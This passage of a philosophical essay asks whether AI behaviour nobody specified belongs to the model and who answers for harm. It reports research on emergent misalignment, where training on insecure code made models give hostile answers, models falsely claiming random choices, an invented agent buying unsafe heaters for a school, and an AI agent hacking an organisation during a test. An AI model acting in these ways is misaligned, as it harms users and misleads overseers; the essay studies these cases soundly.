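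The second control has held up less well. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, confirmed that GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions after the "educational" training. But when they worded the questions like the training requests, with a note about preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%. The secure-code model stayed near zero on both kinds of question. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports rates of 6% to 8% after educational training and 2% to 5% after ordinary insecure code, in three full runs of each, with wide margins of error.

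Other models show the effect too. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used the original code datasets on four models and scored the answers from 0 to 100, where a higher score means better behaviour:

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
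| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The training also made answers less repeatable. Costa and Vicente asked the models to play various characters and rate moral statements from 0 to 5, ten times each, with almost no randomness in the sampling. Before training, GPT-4o's ratings of a statement in the same character never differed by 4 points or more. After training on insecure code, they differed by that much for 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and statement, compared with 2 after training on secure code. Nobody who assembled the flawed programs was trying to change how much a model's moral ratings varied.

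These were large models, and smaller ones are less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, nine with fewer than 200 billion weights, and tried two seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, showed a clear effect with both seeds. Three others showed it with only one, including the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which is as large as DeepSeek-V3.1 itself. For another of the three, Llama 3.1 70B, the second seed narrowly missed statistical significance, so the seeds may differ less than the count suggests.

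The length of training also mattered. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about writing insecure code. An engineer who trains for 40 steps instead of 8 may therefore produce a hostile model without knowing it.

### Where the hostility came from

If the examples contained no hostile opinions, the opinions must have come from somewhere else. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found similar effects in OpenAI's models after training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. The effects also appeared when the researchers gave a model no examples to copy and only rewarded it for incorrect answers. A reward carries very little information,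 so they think the model already represented something like a malicious character, which training made more active.

They looked for it inside GPT-4o and found a pattern of activity they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Costa and Vicente note that the pattern is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. On this account, novelists, screenwriters and others wrote the hostility long before anyone built the model, and training on the flawed code selected it. Training on 200 examples of good behaviour was enough to suppress it again.

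In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) think that the model generalises from its examples in an ordinary way, rather than switching to an evil character, and that people could predict where this will happen. Before the extra training, they measured how far a model's internal representation of a question was from its representation of the training requests. The closer the two were, the more malicious the later answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and data. Examples written as requests for advice also produced much more misalignment than examples with the same content written as code.

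The correlation is strong, but Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best-fitting layer of each network, and both choices make the relationship look tighter. They did find it at many layers. The distance also predicts which questions will get the worst answers, not whether training will make the model malicious at all. This is much less exact than the coin game, where anyone who knows the rules can calculate the answer of 40%.

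Other researchers question how stable the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that apparently minor properties of the examples could create or remove it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that measured rates depend on the questions, the judge that scores the answers and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. They also found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in different ways. Any single percentage is therefore a poor description of what the training produces, although the contrast between secure and insecure code in large models remains.

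### New context, same weights

A response can also change after training has ended, because the context is part of the input. If $x$ is a question, $y$ an answer and $c$ the earlier conversation, the model computes $p(y \mid x, c)$ instead of $p(y \mid x)$. A language model can therefore behave as if it had learned something when only its input has changed, whereas MENACE could change its play only when someone added or removed beads.

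Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two opposing positions before and after a task. In one test, pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. GPT-5's stated positions shifted by 54.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4's by 24.9%. In another, models read long texts by political writers, with no one trying to persuade them, and Grok 4's positions on political questions shifted by 27.2%.

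Some of these changes might have happened without the debate or the reading, since a model that samples its answers can answer a two-way question differently the second time. Sampling can hardly explain much of GPT-5's change on political questions, because its positions there shifted by only 1.7% after it researched a topic online. It may matter more for moral dilemmas, where a model may more often be almost evenly split between two answers. The models' actions also changed, though not always by the same amount as their stated positions. When Geng and colleagues set tasks in which each available action implied a position, GPT-5's choices shifted by 40.6% after the debates.

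A few examples in the context can sometimes have an effect similar to that of the insecure-code experiment. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test in which a language model was given eight pieces of bad financial advice and then answered unrelated questions. When the advice appeared as examples of how to answer, 32.4% of the scored answers were misaligned, compared with 0.7% when it appeared in documents. With bad advice about sports, the rates were 33.8% and 1.0%. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and on each topic the two versions contained the same bad advice in the same order.

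A chatbot may keep a summary of earlier conversations and discard the originals. Suppose a user has found a café open on 9 of 10 visits, or on 90 of 100. Both records fit the note "open 90% of the time". After five more visits on which the café is closed, the first record gives 60% and the second 86%, but the note does not show which is right. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports tests of nine models in which answers based on a memory summary did not change with new evidence in the way that answers based on the full record did. Adding the number of observations to the summary did not reliably fix this, since smaller models made almost no use of it and larger ones gave it too much weight. Two users could therefore get the same answer today and different answers next month because of how software had shortened their histories.

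### Written, set up or intended

The three senses of "specified" apply to these cases as follows:

| Behaviour | Did a person write the output or its probability? | Did people write the procedure? | Did anyone intend the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% heads in the coin game, or a poker program's rate of bluffing | No | Yes | Yes, if they wanted safe play, whatever the number |
| A language model's 70% for the next word | No, though many people wrote the text behind it | Yes | Yes, as a match to the text |
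| Errors that differ with the training seed | No | Yes, and sometimes they typed the seed | No |
| Hostile answers after insecure code | No, though people may have written similar lines for fictional villains | Yes | Not when researchers first found them |
| A changed position after a debate or long reading | No | Yes, and others supplied the context | An opponent in a debate does; the author of a book may never have heard of the model |

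People wrote the procedure in every case, so all of the behaviour was specified if "specified" means only that. But this definition does not distinguish a bluffing rate that the makers wanted from errors that they wanted to avoid. Defenders of this view need a stronger claim, such as that the designers' aims explain the behaviour. That claim works well for poker but fails for the speech models, because the designers had the same aims for all six.

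Intention separates the cases better, but it describes the people, not the machine. When Betley and colleagues first trained a model on insecure code, the hostile answers surprised them. Researchers who now repeat the experiment intend to get hostile answers, although they write none of them. If both experiments used the same starting model, examples and seed, the two trained models could have identical weights. If the first model's hostility was its own because nobody wanted it, the second model's would belong to the researchers, and nobody could find the difference by examining the models.

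## Whether varying responses show control or luck

Nobody can tell from a model's weights whether its behaviour is its own, but an engineer who has the weights can rerun the model from the moment before its answer. Van Inwagen imagined God doing this with Alice, returning her to the moment before her lie. With a language model, the engineer loads the same weights and context, lets the software draw fresh random numbers, and counts the results over repeated runs.

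### A replay that an engineer can run

A single count of the machine's answers gives only the odds of each one. The engineer learns more by changing one thing in the context and counting again.

Here is an invented example. An AI agent buys equipment for a school, and a supplier offers it cheap heaters in a message which admits that they failed a safety test. In 100 runs, the agent declines 97 times. The engineer deletes the sentence about the test, leaves everything else alone and runs the agent another 100 times. It now declines only 12 times. Two other invented agents receive the same messages:

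| Agent | Declines when told of the failed test | Declines when not told |
|---|---|---|
| Careful buyer | 97 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Coin-tosser | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Refuser | 97 of 100 | 97 of 100 |

(Chance typically moves a count near 50 by about 5 in either direction, so counts of 46 and 53 for the coin-tosser would have meant much the same.)

On any one day, all three might send the supplier the same polite refusal, but only the careful buyer's has much to do with the safety test. The coin-tosser's is luck, and the refuser may turn down every offer it gets. When the careful buyer knows about the test, the refuser is just as consistent, so consistency over identical runs is not evidence of control. Only the careful buyer's odds of refusing change when the reason to refuse changes.

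The careful buyer's choice still depends partly on chance. In three of 100 runs it buys the dangerous heaters, although it has the same information and the same odds as in the other 97. If Shabo asked what made the difference, the only answer would be the random draw.

But the draw adds nothing to the agent's control. Suppose a single token decides whether the agent declines, and the engineer sets the temperature to 0. The careful buyer will then always decline when it knows about the failed test and always accept when it doesn't. It is now deterministic and follows the reason perfectly. The coin-tosser's two options are tied, so if the software always breaks ties the same way, it will give the same answer regardless of the message.

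### Guidance control and ownership

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza have an account of control that suits this experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, they distinguish regulative control, the power to do something or do something else instead, from guidance control, which requires no alternative. Suppose a device in a voter's brain would force him to vote for the Greens if he were about to choose anyone else. He votes Green for his own reasons, so the device never acts. He could not have voted differently, but he still seems responsible for his vote.

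Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility requires only guidance control, which an agent has if the mechanism that produces the action is the agent's own and responds to reasons. They look at the mechanism because the voter, with the device in his head, would have voted Green whatever the reasons were. Without the device, his ordinary way of deciding could have led him to vote differently given different reasons.

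If the mechanism had to respond to every good reason, nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible, but responding to just one is too little. Fischer and Ravizza imagine someone who would refuse to pay a thousand dollars for a basketball ticket but would pay two thousand. They require an understandable pattern, in which someone who accepts one reason as sufficient also accepts a stronger one. The pattern must include some moral reasons. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) are stricter about recognising reasons than about acting on them.

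The careful buyer has so far responded to one reason. If the message said that a heater had caught fire in a classroom, and the careful buyer then declined only 40 times, it would resemble the ticket buyer. An engineer would need many more replays, with stronger and weaker reasons, to find out whether its responses follow a pattern.

Fischer and Ravizza hold that whether a mechanism is the agent's own depends on how the agent came to have it. Hypnosis and brainwashing, for example, can produce a mechanism that isn't the agent's own. Replays cannot settle this question of ownership, because two careful buyers with identical weights would produce the same counts even if they had become careful in different ways. Other philosophers think that only the agent's present make-up matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* describes this as a division between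 externalist and internalist theories.

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, suggests that agents come to own a mechanism by learning. His example is Briegel's projective simulation, playing a game in which an attacker shows an arrow before each move and the machine has to block the move. At first the arrows mean nothing to the machine. It learns what they mean from its successes and failures, and Räz thinks that control gradually passes from the designers to the machine as it learns. He says this is a thin kind of agency, in which the machine need not represent any reasons. His account therefore supplies a weak form of one half of guidance control, ownership of the mechanism, and leaves out much of the other half, responsiveness to reasons.

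### Preferences over thousands of choices

If a model's answers come from something like values, its choices should be consistent with each other. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each model to choose between two outcomes, then asked again with the order reversed, so that a model that always answered "A" would be counted as indifferent.

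The researchers looked for cycles, in which a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano, and a piano to a parrot. If a model chose at random within each pair, a quarter of triples would form cycles, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

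Those results are hard to explain as luck, but some of the rankings were strange. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced this ranking. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when they made it rate pairs of countries on a scale with no midpoint, but it chose neutral in every comparison when they added a neutral option.

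The neutral answers show that a forced choice can turn a weak association with a country's name into what looks like a judgement about its people. The model may still be biased, since training may have taught it to produce answers that treat all lives as equal.

Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the words of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. The temperature was 0, so sampling cannot explain the shifts.

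Some preferences are more stable. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) asked nine open-weight models about flights, restaurants and consumer products. The models' choices settled quickly under repeated sampling and stayed largely the same when wording, order or temperature changed, though different models preferred different things.

### When the same model contradicts itself

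In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out that even a perfectly coherent agent can give conflicting answers if a question is ambiguous or the agent doesn't care which answer it gives. They wrote 175 short questions meant to rule out both explanations, asked each one 20 times, and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. On their measure, an even split between two positions counts as 2 and a split of 19 to 1 counts as about 1.2. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06.

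Models with narrow extra training did much worse. When asked 20 times to describe itself, the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time, while a version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. The retrained version is an example of emergent misalignment. If its character changes from one run to the next, it is unclear whether its hostile answers express a single hostile character. The training also lowered its score on a mathematics test by 16 points, so part of the incoherence may be due to general damage.

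The leading models' good scores are less surprising because Graham and colleagues chose questions with high stakes or clear answers. A model that gives consistent answers to an identical question can also still be sensitive to wording. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), three small models gave the same answer to a repeated question more than 99% of the time. But when the researchers had a user suggest the correct answer in three different phrasings, one of the models, Gemma3-4B, reacted the same way to all three in only 7.8% of cases.

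*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) used moral dilemmas, among other choices, to test whether the contradictions could be random slips around one stable set of values. An OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. In every model and dataset tested, the contradictions were too large to come from a single ranking with independent random errors. The alternative explanation, as the title indicates, is that several rankings are at work. This counts against pure luck, but also makes it harder to speak of the model's own preference.

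### Does a stronger reason have more effect?

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, effectively ran the basketball-ticket test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each, at temperature 0. A coherent model should choose a more desirable version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a less desirable one.

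When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when the versions were compared with an unrelated outcome, the model's choices followed the full order of the seven versions in only 59.5% of the comparisons. In the rest, the model chose at least one better version less often than a worse one. The models could evidently recognise the stronger reason, and Fischer and Ravizza are fairly tolerant of agents who recognise a reason and fail to act on it. Still, these reversals look a lot like refusing a ticket at a thousand dollars and buying it at two thousand.

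The score is a flawed measure of responsiveness because a model that never changes its choice also passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, 80.1%, but its choices showed a reliable upward trend in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest figure among the 16 configurations tested. Some of its consistency may therefore come from not changing its choice. This is not necessarily a fault, since no improvement to a trivial outcome should outweigh a disaster.

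Letting the models reason before they answered raised GPT-5.4 Nano's score from 25.3% to 58.2% but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

### Preferences that nobody seems to have trained

Most of these experiments asked models what they would choose, but in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the task they picked. One choice was between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. Models tended to pick the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, even when both jobs involved the same amount of text. This difference was larger in more capable models.

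Companies sell these models partly to do tedious work, so they had no obvious reason to train this preference. It may come from human writing, in which people often complain about such work. Wang and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the models before their later training.

They also found fewer cycles in more capable models' choices between questions. For choices between professional tasks, the trend largely disappeared when they excluded models that strongly favoured either the first option listed or the second.

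A model's preference for a task may also have little effect on its behavior elsewhere. According to Wang and colleagues, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether using models' preferences as incentives improved their work, and found no reliable effect.

Models also don't seem to know their own tendencies especially well. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. The models seem to apply a theory of how AI systems behave to themselves. This is awkward for the view that owning a mechanism includes recognising it as one's own, although people are often wrong about themselves too.

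### Asking a model to toss a coin

A model that controls its own variability should be able to vary its responses on request. To give a fair coin toss in a fresh conversation, it only needs to assign "Heads" and "Tails" a probability of 50% each, because the sampling software then picks between them at random. If it assigns "Heads" 90%, about 90 of every 100 users will get heads, even if the answer seems random to each of them.

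*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models, when asked to flip a coin, came close to an even split in one language but nearly always gave the same side in another. When asked for a random whole number from −10 to 10, most favoured 3, 7, −3 and −7. Most did much better with four-digit PINs, where they had 10,000 options. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports a bias towards 42, probably because the number is so common in the training text.

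A model may say it chose at random when it did not. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined tests of social bias in which models had to choose between two options and sometimes claimed to have picked one at random. Most of them still favoured a particular option, and telling them to answer at random made little difference. This kind of bias can also affect other tasks. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), models failed to distribute the correct answers evenly among the positions in a multiple-choice test, as required.

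So the random draw varies a model's answers, but the model cannot reliably set the odds to match an instruction. This weakens the idea that a model uses chance as a person might toss a coin to settle an argument. Capable models can get round the problem by using a software tool or by working through the steps of a pseudo-random generator in their reasoning. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* notes that they then need a seed, which they don't take from the system clock unless told to.

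A model that is bad at inventing random sequences may still have control over other things it does. People are bad at it too, and typically avoid long runs of heads when they make up coin flips. Success would prove little about control, since poker programs bluff at very good rates that they learned in training.

### Changing a planned rhyme

Replays show that a reason in the context affects the answer, but they don't show what happens in between. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". The model always output the most probable token, so sampling did not affect the result.

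The researchers found patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that it planned the rhyme rather than improvising the line and looking for a rhyme only at the end. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that suppressing the "rabbit" pattern made the model end with "a powerful habit" and changed the words leading up to the rhyme. The researchers also inserted a pattern for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the new line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

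The "rabbit" state meets List's test for a difference-making cause fairly well. Suppressing it changed how the line ended, and inserting it into other poems usually made the model write towards a rabbit. The suppression is better evidence of what the model normally does, because inserting a strong signal shows only that the model can use a plan, not that it would have made one itself.

The researchers found such patterns in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some plans. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) adds that nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check the original result end to end, because the model and the tools are private.

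Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of open models, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on it there. The others kept using the rhyme word in the first line. Models therefore do not always use the information that researchers can read in them.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compared the effect of a plan with that of chance. The researchers changed the rhyme patterns in a family of models and measured how soon the new line departed from the original. In the two smallest models, this change altered the line no more than ordinary sampling did. In models with 8 and 14 billion weights, it altered the line more, so in those models, at least, an internal state influenced the wording more than random sampling did.

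### What the four views can make of the evidence

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that none of this could make a language model a moral agent. "Randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship," he writes, and the case of the careful buyer at temperature 0 supports this. He also holds that a responsible agent's thoughts must mean something to the agent itself, and that it must regard its actions as its own commitments. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and he thinks the same is true of what a model's outputs are about.

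His case is weaker where he infers from how models produce text that reasons do not guide them. He says that training consists of predicting existing text and involves no sampling. That leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model samples answers and receives rewards for them. A statistical mechanism may also still respond to reasons in a regular pattern. Replays can measure that pattern, but not whether the reasons mean anything to the model.

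Johnson could accept every result here, because she would expect a well-designed machine to respond to what its makers care about. The aversion to tedious work is harder for Popa to explain, since she holds that a machine's goals are steps towards what its designers want. She could answer that the aversion is a side effect of training rather than a goal, but it still influences which task a model picks. The aversion is one of the better examples for those who think that learning makes behaviour a machine's own, but it is not obviously the model's own, because the model absorbed it from millions of human writers.

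Briegel and Müller say that an agent's odds belong to it because they come from its history. The replays fit their view of the odds, since the careful buyer's responsiveness is the gap between 97 and 12. The replays do not support their view of chance, because removing the draw makes that agent more responsive.

The results best fit the view that determinism is irrelevant. Coherent preferences are some evidence of goals, and the rhyme experiment is evidence of causal control. The careful buyer's two counts measure almost exactly what Sekatskaya requires, a different choice in different circumstances, but they don't measure List's stricter condition. In List's view, meeting all his conditions for free will would not be enough to make a machine morally responsible.

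Passing any one of these tests does not establish moral autonomy, because each is too easy to pass. An email filter might block 97 of 100 messages that contain a suspicious link, but only 12 of the same messages with the link removed. A printed list of outcomes in order of merit has no cycles, and a coin lands heads and tails at the expected rates. A state that makes a poem end in "rabbit" is a plan to use a word and involves no moral reason.

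A more demanding replay could test why the careful buyer declines the heaters. It may decline them because they could hurt children, or only because the school's rules forbid untested equipment. An engineer could change the rules to allow untested equipment and run the agent another hundred times. If it still declined, the danger would explain its refusal. More runs of the same weights could not show whether the agent had learned to treat danger as a reason or whether its makers had simply trained it to refuse.

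## Who answers for behaviour that nobody specified

In 3 of 100 runs, the careful buyer bought heaters for a school despite having information that they had failed a safety test. Suppose one of the heaters burns a pupil. The agent's makers did not program the purchase, the school did not ask for it, and the agent cannot pay the hospital bill, so it may seem that nobody has to answer for the burn.

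### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines lead to this result. He starts from Fischer and Ravizza's idea that responsibility requires control. The manufacturer of an ordinary device hands control to the user by explaining what the device will do. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

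For learning machines, the argument goes like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. To have control, they must be able to predict what the machine will do, or to intervene when it goes wrong.
3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules in response to surroundings its maker never saw. Neither maker nor operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation, and it may act too quickly or too far away for anyone to intervene.
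4. So neither of them is responsible for what it does, and nor is anyone else.

In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower learn by trial and error how people move around the building. One of them leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its settings since it left the factory. It may be possible to prove that average waiting times will approach a minimum, but that wouldn't help anyone predict what one lift will do on a particular morning. The manufacturer also can't remove all the errors, because the lifts learn by making them.

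Matthias sets determinism aside because he thinks it makes no difference to the practical problem. He is right for the purposes of his argument, which depends on what people can foresee. A lift with no random element would create the same responsibility gap if nobody could work out what it had learned.

### Predicting the rate but not the run

The step about prediction is the weakest. The careful buyer's makers cannot tell which run will go wrong, but they know from testing that about 3 in 100 do. If schools use the agent for 10,000 such offers, its makers should expect about 300 dangerous purchases. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. But people can be to blame without being able to predict the particular harm, as when someone drops bricks from a motorway bridge without knowing which car they will hit.

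So the makers may be responsible for releasing the agent even if they could not have controlled the purchase. Nyholm says something similar about people who knowingly use dangerous equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning. But he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may be no safer system to sell. The lack of a safer system could justify selling the lifts, but it does not settle who should pay when one goes wrong.

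Chatbots are often easier to test than lifts that keep learning after inspection, because a company that fixes a model's weights before release can test the same weights its customers will use.

Testing helps only if people know what to look for. When Betley and colleagues first trained a model on insecure code, they had no reason to expect hostile answers to unrelated questions. But that excuse no longer holds once the risk is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, which spread much faster than he had expected. Whether he was negligent was debatable when worms were new, but nobody would accept the same excuse today. Engineers who now train models on flawed code have a similar warning from the Betley experiment.

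Even if people can be blamed for releasing an agent, some harms will remain for which nobody is to blame. If the makers tested the agent thoroughly, published its error rate and had good reason to think it would prevent more injuries than it caused, releasing it may have been the right decision. If so, the pupil was burned even though nobody did anything wrong.

### Sharing responsibility, or accepting it in advance

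Matthias compares learning machines with conventional programs, whose errors he says are always the programmer's and can always be found. The Therac-25, a radiation treatment machine with conventional software, makes this hard to believe. It gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Leveson and Turner, who studied the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface and a weak response to the first reports.

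Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it can make responsibility hard to assign even when people wrote every rule. It also suggests a reply to Matthias, which is that several people can each be responsible for part of what happened although none of them controlled the whole. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, for instance, insist that designers keep a strong share of responsibility even when a program can rewrite all its rules. But this reply does not help when everyone took reasonable care, because there is then no fault to share.

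People could also agree beforehand who will answer for a machine. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have proposed that a person of sufficiently high rank accept responsibility for whatever a military robot does, including things that person could not have prevented. Somebody would then have to explain, apologise and perhaps resign. But accepting responsibility may not make that person guilty of what the robot does, just as a parent who promises to pay for any window a child breaks has not broken the window.

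Floridi would call the machine accountable but not responsible. People could then modify or delete it, but that would not pay for the pupil's treatment. Recent philosophy gives little support for going further and assigning the remaining responsibility to the machine. Keshet (2026) denies that language models can be moral agents, and List (2025) does not think that free will alone would make a machine morally responsible, so neither view gives a company a reason to blame its product.

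### Paying without being at fault

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. Separating them removes much of the problem, because legal liability does not always require fault. Under strict liability, a person or company owes compensation even after taking every reasonable precaution. In many legal systems, someone who keeps a tiger in a well-built cage must still pay for the injuries it causes, even though nobody specified the tiger's behaviour.

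It may be unjust to blame a careful manufacturer for an accident but fair to make it pay, since it profits from the machine and can spread the cost among its customers. The manufacturer can use the error rate to estimate that cost. If 1 in 100 of the 300 dangerous purchases injures someone and each injury costs $50,000, the expected cost is $150,000, or $15 for each of the 10,000 offers. The manufacturer can add this amount to the price or pay it to an insurer.

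Money doesn't fully replace blame. The pupil's parents may also want somebody to be at fault and to admit it. Sometimes nobody is at fault, as in many other accidents, and then Matthias's gap in moral responsibility remains.

### Which machines count as AI in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets special rules for AI systems, which it defines in terms close to the idea of unspecified behaviour. It describes an AI system as a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

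The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain "autonomy" and "adaptiveness". "Autonomy" means operational autonomy, and a system has enough of it if it can produce an output that no person controlled by hand or "explicitly and exactly specified". "Adaptiveness" means learning during use. It is optional, so a chatbot with fixed weights still counts as an AI system. The Commission approved a draft of the guidelines in February 2025 and issued the final text in July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

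Taken alone, the autonomy condition would include a pocket calculator. The inference requirement does most to narrow the definition, because it is meant to exclude systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". This phrase must refer to the rules that lead from input to output, since people write the training procedure of every AI system. The definition therefore covers a trained spam filter but not a spreadsheet.

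Whether behaviour counts as unspecified does not depend on randomness. A program that rolls a die gives varying results, but its behaviour should not count as unspecified, because a person wrote its rules. The spam filter's behaviour does count, even if it always treats the same message the same way.

However, whether a system falls within the definition does not depend only on whether people specified its behaviour. According to the guidelines, a chess program that searches through moves and scores them with a ready-made formula is outside the definition. An early expert system for medical diagnosis is inside, although doctors supplied its knowledge, because it draws its own conclusions from that knowledge. A program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average is outside, although nobody wrote the number it gives, because the Commission considers it too simple.

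The definition determines only which systems the AI Act can apply to, and the Commission expects the Act to impose no obligations on the great majority of them. Whether a victim gets compensation depends on other laws.

### Products that go on learning

One of them is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. The new directive treats software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer.

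Victims must prove that they suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must consider any ability the product has "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale. According to the directive's introductory recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that results. Matthias saw a maker's inability to predict a machine as a reason to excuse the maker, whereas the directive keeps the maker liable because it chose to build such a machine.

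Matthias also imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns to gallop because this saves battery power, then runs into a child and injures him. Under the directive, the child's family could argue that people are entitled to expect a toy that does not knock children over. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after sale, but not if it comes from software within their control. The recitals specifically mention machine-learning algorithms. If the robot's learning changes it substantially, it legally counts as a new product from that moment, which restarts the usual ten-year limit on claims. Manufacturers also cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect in a warning.

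Unpredictability can still help a manufacturer through the "development risk defence", which frees it from liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the best knowledge available anywhere, not what the company knew. A surprising defect may still have been discoverable. Hardly anyone expected that training a model on insecure code would make it praise Nazis, but a few dozen ordinary questions would have revealed it. The defence would be more likely to succeed for a fault that a machine learns only after years in one particular building. Member states may remove the defence for specific types of product if they can justify this in the public interest.

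Because a chatbot's answers vary, victims may be unable to make it repeat the one that harmed them. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume that the chatbot was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, once the victim shows that this is likely. The victim does not have to explain how the AI system works internally. The company may try to rebut the presumption.

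The executive in the lift would get nothing under these rules, because they do not cover purely financial losses. Companies cannot claim at all, and a manufacturer isn't liable for a product that it never put on the market or into service. The directive would therefore be of little use to an organisation that an AI agent hacked during a test. Regulators may still act in such cases. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents of this kind.

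National negligence and contract laws still apply where the directive does not. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after incidents with AI agents, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over bringing them back.

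### "The AI did it" in California

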